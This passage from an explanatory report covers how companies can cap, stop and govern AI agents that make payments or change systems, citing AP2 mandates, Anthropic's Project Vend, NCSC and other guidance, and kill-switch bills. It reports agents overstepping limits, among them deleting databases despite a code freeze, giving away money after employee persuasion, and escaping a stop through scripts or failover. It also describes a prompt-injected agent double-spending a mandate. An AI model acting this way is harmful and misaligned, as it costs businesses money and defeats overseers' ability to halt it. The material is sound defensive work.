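### A limit on the total

Suppose an agent with a $100 ceiling misreads the returns policy and issues 500 mistaken refunds of $90. Every one of them passes the check, and the company loses $45,000. Aldridge and Krawciw therefore add a second limit:

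Sum of v(a) over all actions in the past Δ ≤ K(s)

Δ (delta) is the length of a time window, and K(s) is the most that the agent may pay out within it. If K(s) is $5,000 and the window is 24 hours, the agent can issue only 55 of the mistaken refunds, worth $4,950 in total. In the proposal, a breach halts everything the agent does on its own until someone has reviewed the breach, so the agent does not start again just because the window has passed.

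The limit also applies over a rolling window, so refunds made just before and just after midnight count together. If the limit reset at midnight, an agent could issue $4,950 of refunds at 11:50 p.m. and another $4,950 twenty minutes later.

A company can set the daily refund limit from its ordinary refunds. If they come to about $3,000 a day and reached $4,200 on the busiest day of the year, a limit of $5,000 leaves some room. Valid claims would exceed it after a product recall, and the reviewer could then raise it for a week. The limit is much worse at catching mistakes that add up slowly. An agent that pays $1,000 a day in wrong refunds on top of the usual $3,000 brings the total to only $4,000, and costs the company $30,000 over 30 days. Someone would have to check a sample of the refunds to find the error.

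### What to count, and when

Separate limits add up, as they did for the twenty copies of the refund agent. Aldridge and Krawciw want a limit on the combined total wherever several agents depend on the same model vendor or send payments through the same software, because one vendor update could change the behaviour of all of them at once.

Separate budgets for each recipient cause a similar problem. Dakota, a payments provider, lets customers give an agent a budget for each payee. According to its documentation, each new payee would add another budget, so the agent could spend more without anyone approving a larger amount. Dakota therefore refuses to add a payee unless the rule also limits the total amount or the number of payments within a time window. Replacing one payee with another also counts as an addition, because the new payee's budget is unused.

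The software has to count a payment before its commit point. Suppose the payment company confirms each refund after five minutes, and the agent sends thirty $90 refunds a minute. If the software counts only confirmed refunds, the agent has sent 150 of them, worth $13,500, while the total still reads zero. A safer procedure reserves the money first:

1. The software checks the limit and adds the refund to the total in a single step, so that two agents cannot both use the last of the allowance.
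2. It sends the refund with a key that identifies it.
3. If the payment company definitely refuses the refund, the software subtracts the amount again.
4. If no answer arrives, the amount stays in the total until someone has found out what happened. A retry with the same key does not count twice.

During an outage at the payment company, unconfirmed refunds would use up the allowance and valid claims would have to wait. This is inconvenient, but otherwise the business would keep paying refunds without knowing how much it had already paid.

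### Limits that outside companies check

An internal limit covers only payments that pass through the company's own software. A payment method can instead carry its own limits, which the other businesses in the transaction check. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does this for purchases. When Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards, it also released version 0.2, which lets an agent buy something while the user is away. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced in April that its work on agent payments would draw on AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent.

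Suppose an office manager wants an agent to buy a printer for no more than $200. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how such a purchase works:

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, which are signed permissions with conditions. The checkout mandate describes what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate limits how it may pay.
2. A screen that runs on ordinary code, with no language model, shows both mandates to the manager. Once she approves, the software behind it signs them. They name the agent's public key, so only that agent can use them.
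3. The agent finds a printer, and the shop signs the exact basket and price. The agent then signs "closed" mandates for that basket.
4. The credential provider, such as the digital wallet that holds the company's card, checks the payment against the manager's conditions and issues a payment token.
5. The shop checks the basket against the checkout mandate, and the payment processor checks that the token belongs to this purchase.

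If the manager is present, she approves the final basket, so no open mandate is needed. All checks must run in ordinary code, even if the shop or credential provider uses a language model for other work.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the conditions on payment:

| Condition | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Amount range | The smallest and largest single payment |
| Allowed payees | Which merchants the agent may pay |
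| Allowed payment instruments | Which cards or accounts it may use |
| Execution date | When the payment may take place |
| Recurrence | How often the agent may reuse the mandate, and how many times |
| Budget | The total across repeated payments |

The amount range corresponds to κ(s) and the budget to K(s), although the budget covers the mandate's whole lifetime instead of a rolling window. If the agent has already spent $850 of a $1,000 budget, a $200 purchase fails. A mandate can also expire, and AP2 recommends the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish the task. The specification's example permits up to $200 at one merchant for one hour.

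In AP2, a checker treats any condition it does not recognise as failed, which is a good safe default. AP2's payment token is also much narrower in scope than the token the PocketOS agent found. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the credential provider releases the token only after checking the final payment mandate, which ties the token to one transaction. Someone who stole it could not use it for a different basket.

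### Weak points in the protocol

AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which a web page or message contains instructions that divert an agent, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. Yet its protection against double spending depends partly on the agent, which must not sign a second purchase under the same mandate unless it has received a rejection of the first. The credential provider, the card network and the processor "may" reject overlapping purchases but are not required to. If none of them does, a diverted agent could present the manager's $200 mandate for two baskets at once and spend close to $400. The documentation suggests that ordinary code should check each purchase before it is signed with the agent's key, which would help. A company should still ask its credential provider whether it rejects overlapping purchases.

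The definition of the budget also does not specify who must keep the running total. If a mandate allows two cards from different providers, each provider might be unaware of what the agent has spent on the other card.

The units are also confusing. AP2 defines the amount range in whole cents, but its example gives a maximum of 100.50, which is not a whole number. The budget's definition names no unit, and its example looks like dollars. A developer who entered a $1,000 budget as 100000 cents could authorise $100,000 if the checking software treated the figure as dollars. Citigroup's trader made a similar mistake by typing a monetary value into a field for the number of units.

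Under the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to shops, the AP2 mandates that set these limits take effect only if both the business and the platform support them. In July 2026, *AP2*, a page by the website-scanning company Lumar, described adoption as "early pilots". That is a vendor's judgement, but there is little sign yet that most purchasing agents could rely on AP2.

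A purchase can pass even a perfect check and still be a bad one. If the agent buys a $180 printer that does not take the office's cartridges, the price is within the limit and every signature is valid. The manager could have named an exact model in the checkout mandate, but she would have had to do more of the shopping herself. AP2's records would show what she approved and what the agent bought, but the protocol leaves others to resolve disputes. The records might even weaken her complaint, since they prove that she authorised a purchase of this kind.

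### A shop run by a model

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase of an experiment that tested how often a model makes poor decisions about small sums. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

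According to the model's instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, the shop would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0, the inventory held about 30 of each product, and orders should not be "excessively larger than this". So the limit on purchases was a sentence in a prompt, like Lemkin's code freeze, and it did not mention price or profit.

The shop lost money. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and the model quoted prices without researching what the cubes cost. The shop's steepest loss came from buying many cubes to sell for less than it had paid. Employees also talked the model into giving out discount codes and free items. When one employee pointed out that nearly all customers qualified for the 25 percent staff discount, the model announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. For a time,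 it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

Most of these mistakes were too small for a $100 limit to stop. A rule in the checkout software that rejected any price below cost would have blocked the loss-making sales of the cubes, whatever the customer had said to the model.

The second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic rates forced procedures among the most useful changes. The model had to check both price and delivery time with its research tools before quoting either, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic waits. The inventory system now showed what each item had cost. The model could also collect payment before ordering, but it could not pay suppliers itself, so a person was involved in every purchase.

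This evidence is useful, but it cannot show how much each change contributed, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same phase and had no second shop for comparison. Its employees had also begun to tire of haggling.

Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a manager, a second agent built on the same model, and required its approval for financial decisions. This probably did not help. Although discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items halved, refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks the two agents had the same blind spots.

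The shift from discounts to refunds shows why a total should cover every way of giving money away. Suppose a shop grants 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $15 in a month, which costs $350. If a limit on discounts alone cuts their number by 80 percent but refunds triple, the limit would seem to work because discounts fall from $200 to $40, even though the total cost rises to $490.

In one case, an employee proposed a contract to fix the price of onions for delivery in January, and both agents were ready to agree to 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. Another employee then told them that an American law of 1958 bans such contracts. A $500 spending limit would not have blocked the contract, because the problem was unrelated to the amount.

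### Actions that have no price

A spending limit doesn't stop an agent from changing a supplier's bank details, because the change itself costs nothing. Suppose an agent makes the change because of a forged e-mail, and the company pays that supplier $40,000 a month. The limit doesn't stop the later payments either, because each is for a normal amount and appears to go to an approved supplier. If the supplier complains after two months, the company has sent $80,000 to a thief.

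Aldridge and Krawciw suggest that companies score such actions on their own scale of severity and include them in the same system of ceilings. This works for the ceiling on one action, since a company can rate any change of bank details above it. It works less well for the ceiling on the total, because the scores can't sensibly be added to dollars or always to each other. If correcting an address scores 1 and closing an account scores 10, ten address corrections use up as much of the limit as one closed account. Separate limits for each type of action would be clearer, such as 20 address corrections an hour and no changes of bank details.

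An opinion piece in Gulf News argues that an agent that reviews invoices does not need permission to release money or change a supplier's bank details. It could draft the change for a clerk, who would phone the supplier on a number already on file. Ordinary software should then make the change. In IT Brew, Avinash Rajeev of PwC advises using fixed scripts for critical tasks, partly because a script can save the original state in an "undo file". A record of the old bank details would let the company correct the next payment quickly, but would not recover a payment already sent.

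A promise to a customer also has no price at the time the agent makes it. Aldridge and Krawciw cite a tribunal ruling that held Air Canada liable for what its chatbot told a customer. A limit in the refund software would not catch such a promise, because the agent makes it in an ordinary message without calling a payment tool.

### Payments already on their way

Stopping an agent leaves its earlier payments in different states, and staff have to deal with each one separately.

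| State of the payment | What staff can do |
|---|---|
| Waiting in the company's own queue | Cancel it |
| Sent, but without an answer | Ask the payment company whether it went through before trying again |
| Accepted but still pending | Ask for a cancellation, which may come too late |
| Scheduled for a later date | Cancel it where it is scheduled |
| Completed | Ask for the money back, or make a compensating charge if the terms allow it |

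A scheduled payment may go through days after the agent has stopped, because an AP2 payment mandate can name a future date. Disabling the agent's signing key would prevent new purchases under an open mandate, but would not withdraw those the agent has already signed. AP2 recommends that the agent's software let users manage their active mandates, but the specification doesn't cover any way to manage them elsewhere. A company that has lost control of that software may have to wait for the mandates to expire, which is another reason to set early expiry dates.

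The method of payment affects how much a company can recover from a mistake. AP2 began with cards, where a buyer can often dispute a charge, and its developers plan to support real-time bank transfers, which are usually final. Suppose a company recovers 70 percent of the money from mistaken card payments but only 10 percent from mistaken transfers. If its limit on a card payment is $100, a mistaken payment at that limit costs $30 on average. The limit on a transfer would have to be about $33 to keep the average loss the same.

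A company can also hold refunds in its own queue before sending them. At thirty a minute, the agent needs about 17 minutes to issue its 500 mistaken refunds. If the software holds each one for an hour and someone notices the mistake within an hour of the first refund, staff can cancel all $45,000 before any of it leaves. Card refunds often take days to arrive anyway, so few customers would mind the extra hour. The same delay would be useless for an agent trying to buy concert tickets the moment they go on sale, so the amount in that agent's mandate has to be one the buyer can afford to lose.

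## What official guidance and law require of a stop control

Trading firms in the EU must be able to cancel all their orders at once. Few other companies are legally required to be able to stop their own software, so for most business agents the closest thing to an official standard is advice. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has given some of the most specific advice on stopping an agent. It published *Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI* on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took actions nobody had authorised.

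### Why ending the process may not be enough

The NCSC says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the NCSC also warns that stopping the AI process may not be enough. Operators may also need to restrict the agent's network access quickly and interrupt its communication with the model.

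The process is the running program that sends text to the model and carries out the tool calls that come back. Killing it stops more than the cancel functions Khan tested, because any leftover threads end with it. But an agent can start work that doesn't depend on its own process. For example, the refund agent might write a script to pay 2,000 claims and run it on another server. The script would keep paying after an operator killed the agent's process. Systems such as Kubernetes also restart programs that stop unexpectedly, so the agent itself may be running again within seconds unless someone disables the restart.

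| Where to interrupt | What stops | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's process | The program that runs the agent | Scripts it started elsewhere, other copies, an automatic restart |
| Network access | New calls from behind the blocked boundary | Damage to local files, jobs already handed to outside services |
| The link to the model | New decisions | Commands the software has already received, scripts that need no model |
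| Credentials | Calls to systems that check for revocation | Calls to systems that do not check |

None of these recalls a refund that the payment company has accepted.

A network block is often the best first step because it can stop the agent and its scripts together, whatever they are doing. It works only if all their traffic passes through a boundary that the company controls. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) lists the NCSC's four levels of network restriction. Level 1 lets the agent reach the whole internet, level 2 allows only approved destinations, and level 3 allows only the model's own service. Level 4 allows no outside connections, so the model runs inside the sandbox. A refund agent that calls the payment company directly cannot work at any level stricter than 2. At that level, an operator can halt its refunds by removing the payment company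 from the list of approved destinations.

Some firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections, so the operator may have to close the ones already open. The block also cuts off replies, so if thirty refunds are awaiting an answer when it takes effect, staff will have to contact the payment company some other way to ask about each one.

Making an agent read-only instead of cutting it off would have saved Lemkin's records, but a read-only agent can still leak data. Heaton explains that this can happen when the agent can see private data, read outside content and make outbound connections. For example, it could put the data into a web address and then visit that address.

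An operator can disconnect an agent from its model by disabling the key the agent uses with the model vendor. The agent's software then receives no further instructions. If all the company's agents share one key, this stops every one of them. At level 4 there is no outside vendor, so the operator has to shut down the server that runs the model.

### A credential that outlives the stop

Companies often give agents credentials that expire after an hour, so that a stolen one is soon useless. Many of these are self-contained tokens. Each holds the agent's identity, permissions and expiry time, along with the signature of the login service that issued it. A payment system checks the signature and expiry time, then accepts the request without contacting the login service. This is fast, and payments continue when the login service is down, but the payment system cannot detect that someone has revoked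 the token.

With the refund agent's script, a stop could go like this:

1. At 10:00 the login service issues a token that is valid until 11:00.
2. At 10:10 a manager ends the agent's process and revokes its access. The login service will issue no more tokens to it.
3. The script on the other server still holds the 10:00 token, and the payment system accepts it for another 50 minutes.

At thirty $60 refunds a minute, the script could pay out $90,000 after the manager believed that everything had stopped.

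Shortening the token lifetime to five minutes reduces the worst case to about $9,000, but the agent has to request twelve times as many tokens. The payment system could instead check every request with the login service. Revocation would then take effect at once, but payments would halt whenever the login service failed. If the payment system stored each answer for 30 seconds, it would contact the login service less often and let through at most $900 after a stop.

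In May, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies published guidance that favours frequent checks. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* quotes its call for "continuous runtime authentication", with a central point that decides on each action. This is hard for a company whose agents use a dozen outside services, because it can't change how those services check tokens. But it can find out beforehand which services would keep accepting a revoked token.

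The NCSC suggests another method, which is to keep the credential away from the agent. The agent sends its request to a proxy, a program between it and the payment system, and the proxy adds the credential. The script would then have no token to copy, and an operator could stop both the script and the agent at the proxy. The proxy needs strong protection, because anyone who broke into it could use every credential it holds.

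Operators also have to find all of an agent's credentials. The NCSC counts API keys, access that users have granted through OAuth, and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's blast radius. Some agents also hold a refresh token, which is used only to obtain new tokens, so revoking the hour-long token but not the refresh token would leave the agent able to fetch a replacement. Finding and revoking them all is much easier if each agent has its own identity, as the NCSC recommends, because an operator can then revoke everything under that identity without affecting people or other agents.

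### Readiness, and the status of the advice

The NCSC suggests that organisations run their first experiments with autonomous agents during office hours, and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon, and its customers discovered the consequences on Saturday. The NCSC also says that critical instructions may need repeating in long tasks where the software compresses the model's context, as happened to Summer Yue. It advises organisations not to rely on prompting alone.

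It also encourages them to make an agent's activity easy for outsiders to trace, for instance by using internet addresses that anyone can look up. Outsiders may notice the harm first, as the exchange did with Citigroup's duplicate orders, and they can ask for a stop if they can identify the agent's owner. After a stop, staff need records to find out what the agent did. The NCSC recommends keeping the agent's transcripts along with network and access logs, if possible in a form that nobody can alter.

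The NCSC also warns that agents might find and exploit weaknesses in the controls around them. The stop control should therefore be somewhere the agent can't access. An agent could change or switch off a stop program that runs under its own account.

The NCSC's August advice is interim. The NCSC is preparing formal guidance to replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, but there is no sign that it had done so by late November. Two later NCSC publications cover other subjects. One, from September, is about using agents to defend networks, as described in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. The other, from 24 November, is about attackers who use agents, as summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

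TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that the UK government is likely to add AI measures to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with a focus on reporting incidents. A manager at Okta, which sells identity management software, hopes the bill will also cover kill switches.

### Reversibility over efficiency

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in *NCSC statement in response to recent incidents resulting from frontier AI evaluations* that detecting an incident after it happens would not be enough on its own. The joint guidance from May puts more weight on what happens before the stop, advising organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to plan for "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

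For a single decision, this principle favours the slower option whenever it is easier to undo. By that principle, Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions should have covered its API from the start, even if that required some extra storage.

The guidance also recommends adopting agents gradually, beginning with clearly defined, low-risk tasks. A shop might have its agent draft refunds for a clerk for a month, then let it pay those under $20 by itself, and only later those up to $100. The number of refunds matters more than the number of weeks. If the agent gets 600 refunds right in a row, its true error rate on refunds of that kind is probably below about 0.5 percent. This is weak evidence about larger claims, which may be more complicated or attract more fraud, so the shop should start counting again at each stage.

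Dave Chismon, who is responsible for architecture at the NCSC, has warned that more research is needed on how to prove that actions thought to be low-risk really are, ITPro reports. In the NCSC's framework for defensive agents, the lowest-risk tasks are often those in which the agent advises a person and does not touch the system.

The agencies say agents should ideally do only low-risk, non-sensitive work, which would rule out most agents that delete cloud resources or edit customer records. The Australian Signals Directorate also asks organisations to consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent, or whether they could drop the task. A shop that refunds every broken item under $20 without question needs only a short script, and a customer can't get a larger refund from it by writing a persuasive message.

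### The EU's stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a law passed in 2024, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

The Act divides the duties between a provider and a deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and markets or uses it under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its business. If an employer buys an agent that ranks job applicants, the vendor is the provider and has to build the stop into the product where that is technically feasible, or specify measures for the employer to put in place. The employer is the deployer and has to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. The employer must also suspend the agent if it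 has reason to think its use endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. An employer that built the agent itself would have both sets of duties.

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices.

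Many business agents will still be outside Article 14 after those dates, because a system's risk category depends mainly on what people use it for. The listed uses include hiring, education, credit decisions about individuals, policing and the safety of critical infrastructure. They don't include refunding a lamp, correcting an address or deploying a shop's website, however much money a mistake could cost. None of the agents at Replit, PocketOS or Amazon would clearly have counted as high-risk. But a company can make an agent high-risk by giving it a new task. If the refund agent also began to decide which customers may pay in instalments, it would probably be assessing their creditworthiness, which is a listed use.

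The Act does not define a "safe state", and it can be hard to find one for an agent. For example, an agent might move customer records between systems. If it copies each record before deleting the original, a stop between the two steps leaves a harmless duplicate, but if it deletes first and then copies from memory, a stop between the steps loses the record. The order of the steps determines whether a halt is safe, so someone has to choose that order in advance. Choosing a safe order is good practice for refund agents too, although the Act doesn't require it of them.

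### Bills in the US Congress

In the United States, the proposals that mention a kill switch mostly concern companies that develop the largest models. Four bills from 2026 are relevant, and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes three of them.

| Bill | What it would do | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | Makes large developers keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, and lets the government order it | Introduced on 23 July |
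| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | Requires a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the country | Blocked from a fast track on 16 September |
| Frontier Act (House) | Requires audits, and lets the commerce secretary restrict development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced in July |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (House) | Asks a federal standards body for guidelines on finding and controlling agents | Announced on 9 September |

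The AI Kill Switch Act has the most detailed requirements. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, it would apply to a company that runs an AI system, offers it to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it, if the system was developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power. The company would have to be able to stop the model from processing new requests, cut off users, reduce the model's computing power, disable individual capabilities or shut the model down.

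The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after finding that a serious incident had occurred, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, or unintended behaviour causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate to the danger, so officials might start by ordering one capability disabled. The developer would carry out the order, because the bill gives the government no switch of its own. A company that defied an emergency shutdown order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*.

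Senator John Kennedy's bill would instead let developers decide when to use the switch. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul objected, which stopped that request but did not defeat the bill. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports Paul's worry that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and software that helps doctors prescribe drugs. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the proposal as a delay.

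None of the four appears to have become law. The House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), was introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9917. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that the House had one working week left in mid-September before a break until after the elections, and that the Senate's AI bills had no timetable for a vote. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

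### Stopping a model and stopping an agent

Even if Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act, it would do very little for a shop with a runaway refund agent. The shop is not a covered developer, so it would have no duty to build a stop, and its losses would be far below the $100 million threshold. The official process would also be far too slow to stop an incident like the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds. The secretary has to consult two other officials, and the developer then acts "as soon as practicable".

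The developer and the shop also control different things. The developer can refuse requests from the shop's account, which has the same effect as cutting the link to the model. But it usually can't tell which of the shop's agents is at fault, and it can't control the payment credentials, the script on the other server or the refunds already on their way. The shop controls most of those, but it can't shut down the model for anyone else. If the model itself became dangerous, each customer would have to discover the problem and act on it separately, even if they all had excellent stop controls.

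Neither kind of stop can replace the other, so a company still needs a way to halt a particular agent even if the vendor says its model has a kill switch. If a company runs a downloaded model on its own servers, the developer may be unable to halt it, which would leave the company's own stop as the only one.

The Stop Rogue AI Act comes closest to dealing with business agents. It calls for guidelines on how organisations should track their agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do, but organisations would not necessarily have to follow them. TechTarget advises technology chiefs to write the ability to intervene into their vendor contracts and internal rules before any law requires it.

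### When every customer loses the same model

TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) points to the main business objection, which is that an order to halt a model would interrupt every company running agents on it, possibly thousands, including those whose agents were working properly. Most would have no say in the decision and might get no warning, since the AI Kill Switch Act requires developers to notify affected users only where possible.

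According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), the Department of Commerce had already used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. Lieu cites this as a reason for clearer powers. It also suggests that customers can lose access to a model by government order whether or not his bill passes.

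Supporters can reply that the bill allows for smaller steps. Disabling a model's hacking abilities might leave refund agents unaffected, and developers might have to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. These steps help, but an agent that worked well on one version of a model may behave differently on another. In Khan's tests, one model was more than three times as likely as another to request the combination of actions that got past an approval gate. Officials may also order the developer to halt the earlier version if it has the same dangerous flaw.

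The stronger reply is that companies need a fallback procedure anyway. Google's Vertex AI outage of February 2026 disrupted every customer's Gemini models with no official involved. A company that cannot survive a day without its model already has a problem, and a shutdown law would only add one more way to lose access to the model.

How hard it is to prepare depends on the work. Suppose a shop's agent handles 600 refund requests a day, each of which would take a clerk six minutes. Without the agent, the shop would need 60 hours of work a day, or eight clerks. If 400 of the requests are for less than $20, a fixed script could pay those for a few days, and three clerks could handle the rest. The shop would lose some money to bad claims, but a daily cap could limit the loss. A hospital that relies on a model to check prescriptions has no such simple substitute, so Paul's concern is much more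 serious there. That is a good argument for gradual orders and for exempting some uses, but a weak one against requiring developers to be able to halt a model.

A second vendor is the obvious backup for a company that can't return to manual work. The company should test its agent on that vendor's model beforehand, with the same limits and approval gates. It should also expect a slow start, because the first vendor's other customers may all be switching at the same time.

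An automatic backup can also undo the company's own stop. Suppose a manager tries to stop the refund agent by disabling its key with the model vendor. The agent's software treats the failed connection as an outage, switches to the second vendor and keeps issuing refunds. To prevent this, the software should check for a stop order before it switches, and the manager needs a single control that disables both keys.

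## How business and development owners divide responsibility

A control that disables all of an agent's keys is useful only if somebody has the authority to use it. In many companies, the business owner can tell which changes would harm the company, but the development owner, who works in a different team, controls the agent and its credentials and so can halt it.

Suppose an online shop has an agent that writes and deploys small changes to its order system. One Thursday the agent proposes removing an order status called "hold" because no order in the database has it. The engineers think the change is harmless. The head of orders knows that staff use the status only at weekends, to keep suspicious orders from shipping until someone has checked them. She could prevent the mistake by telling the engineers this, but nobody asks her. If the change goes live and 40 suspicious orders worth $300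 each ship on Saturday, the shop could lose $12,000 of goods. When she notices the problem that day, she may not know how to stop the agent.

The shop also depends on outside suppliers for the model, the agent product and the hosting platform. Any of them can change something that affects the agent, such as the model version or how the platform handles deletions, without either owner hearing about it.

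### Five questions to answer before an agent goes live

In May 2026 the NCSC published a post alongside the joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. According to the copy in New Business, before an organisation connects an agent to real systems or data, it should be clear about who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors its behaviour, who reviews incidents and who can stop it.

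The NCSC also wants these people to be "empowered and incentivised to intervene if necessary". Incentives matter because an engineer whose manager criticised her for the last false alarm will probably wait longer before stopping an agent again, even if she has the formal authority to do so.

The shop's head of orders should at least share in approving the agent's access and reviewing incidents, and she needs a way to stop the agent herself. If the shop answered all five questions with "the platform team", which built the agent, the same people would approve its access, judge its behaviour and review its failures, and nobody who understands the "hold" status would take part.

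The Australian Signals Directorate advises that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. It also says agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to their own logs. Its guidance is organized by stage, from design to operation, and notes whether each stage matters most to developers, vendors or operators. However, "operator" covers both the head of orders and the platform team, so the shop still has to divide the operator's duties between them.

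### Singapore's division of duties inside a company

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a framework for AI agents in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

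IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates how a company might divide duties among four groups:

| Group | Main duties | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Set goals, permitted uses, limits on data access and the process for escalating problems | Decide whether an agent may change the order system at all |
| Product teams | Design, build, test and monitor the agent, and control its gradual release | Run the agent and the release system |
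| Security teams | Set baseline protections, model threats and attack the agent in tests | Try to make the agent deploy a harmful change |
| Users | Use the agent responsibly, complete training and report faults | Report orders that ship when they should not |

The head of orders does not fit neatly into any of these groups. She might help set the permitted uses as a department head, but otherwise she is a user who reports faults after they happen. IMDA recommends procedures for taking a malfunctioning agent offline, but its list of duties gives no group the authority to stop or restart one.

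The framework's case study of PwC Singapore comes closer to what the shop needs. The company's agent drafts sections of internal reports. A named "use case owner" on the business side is accountable for whether the agent suits its purpose and has proper human oversight. A separate engineering team builds and monitors the agent and deals with changes to the model. A risk team advises on controls, and specialists review each draft. The shop's agent is riskier because a bad change to an order system can do harm within seconds, while a bad draft does little harm until someone relies on it.

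Another company in the framework, Dayos, would not let the shop's agent deploy anything. Dayos sorts its internal IT requests by how severe a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60 percent of requests alone and proposes fixes for another 30 percent, which an engineer must approve. The agent may not handle the remaining 10 percent, which include production deployments and changes to permissions. This is the safest arrangement, and a shop that chooses another should be able to explain what it gains. If engineers would have to read every change anyway, the shop may gain very little from letting the agent deploy them.

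### Where a supplier's responsibility ends

IMDA advises companies to set out each supplier's obligations in its contract, particularly on security, performance and data protection. It also suggests asking suppliers for keys with narrow permissions, a separate identity for each agent and logs of its tool calls. If a supplier cannot provide these, the company should consider another product or give the agent a smaller job.

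The drug company MSD limits its dependence on suppliers in another way. Many of its software vendors now include agents in their products, and MSD by default confines each agent to its own vendor's product. Vendors may have tested their agents only in their own systems. Under this default, an agent built into the shop's marketing software could not edit orders.

AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* applies the company's usual "shared responsibility" model to AgentCore, its platform for building and running agents. AWS secures the infrastructure that runs its services, and the customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud. SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) describes the customer's part as securing whatever it puts in the cloud, and reports that many early customers wrongly assumed the provider would safeguard their data.

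This division works fairly well for break-ins. The provider is responsible if an intruder gets in through a flaw in its infrastructure, and the customer is responsible if the intruder gets in because the customer chose a weak password. The division works less well when an agent deletes a database with a valid key. The infrastructure has worked as designed, so the customer is likely to be held responsible for the loss. But the customer usually can't add a waiting period to the provider's delete operation or create a narrower type of key than the provider offers.

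The same gap was behind the dispute between Crane and Railway, and Amazon's "user error" explanation of its outage also left open who could have limited the damage. AWS acknowledges in *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* that agents acting at machine speed raise new questions for information security. A more useful division of responsibility would list each destructive operation and whether the provider can delay it, reverse it or exclude it from a key's permissions. A customer can draw up this list from the documentation and test the entries that matter most.

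### Contracts and insurance

A company may recover only part of its losses from a software supplier, because contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability, often at an amount based on the customer's fees. Suppose the shop pays $500 a month for hosting and its contract caps liability at twelve months' fees. If the shop loses an order database worth $200,000, it can recover at most $6,000, or 3 percent, and probably only if the supplier was at fault. The shop's own customers can still make claims against it, as an Air Canada customer did after the airline's chatbot gave wrong information.

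A small customer is unlikely to negotiate a much higher liability cap. It will usually gain more from checking practical terms, such as how long the platform keeps deleted data, how soon a revoked key stops working, how much notice the vendor gives before changing a model, and whether anyone answers urgent requests at weekends. PocketOS needed its data back on a Saturday so that its customers could collect their cars, and a payment from Railway months later would not have helped with that.

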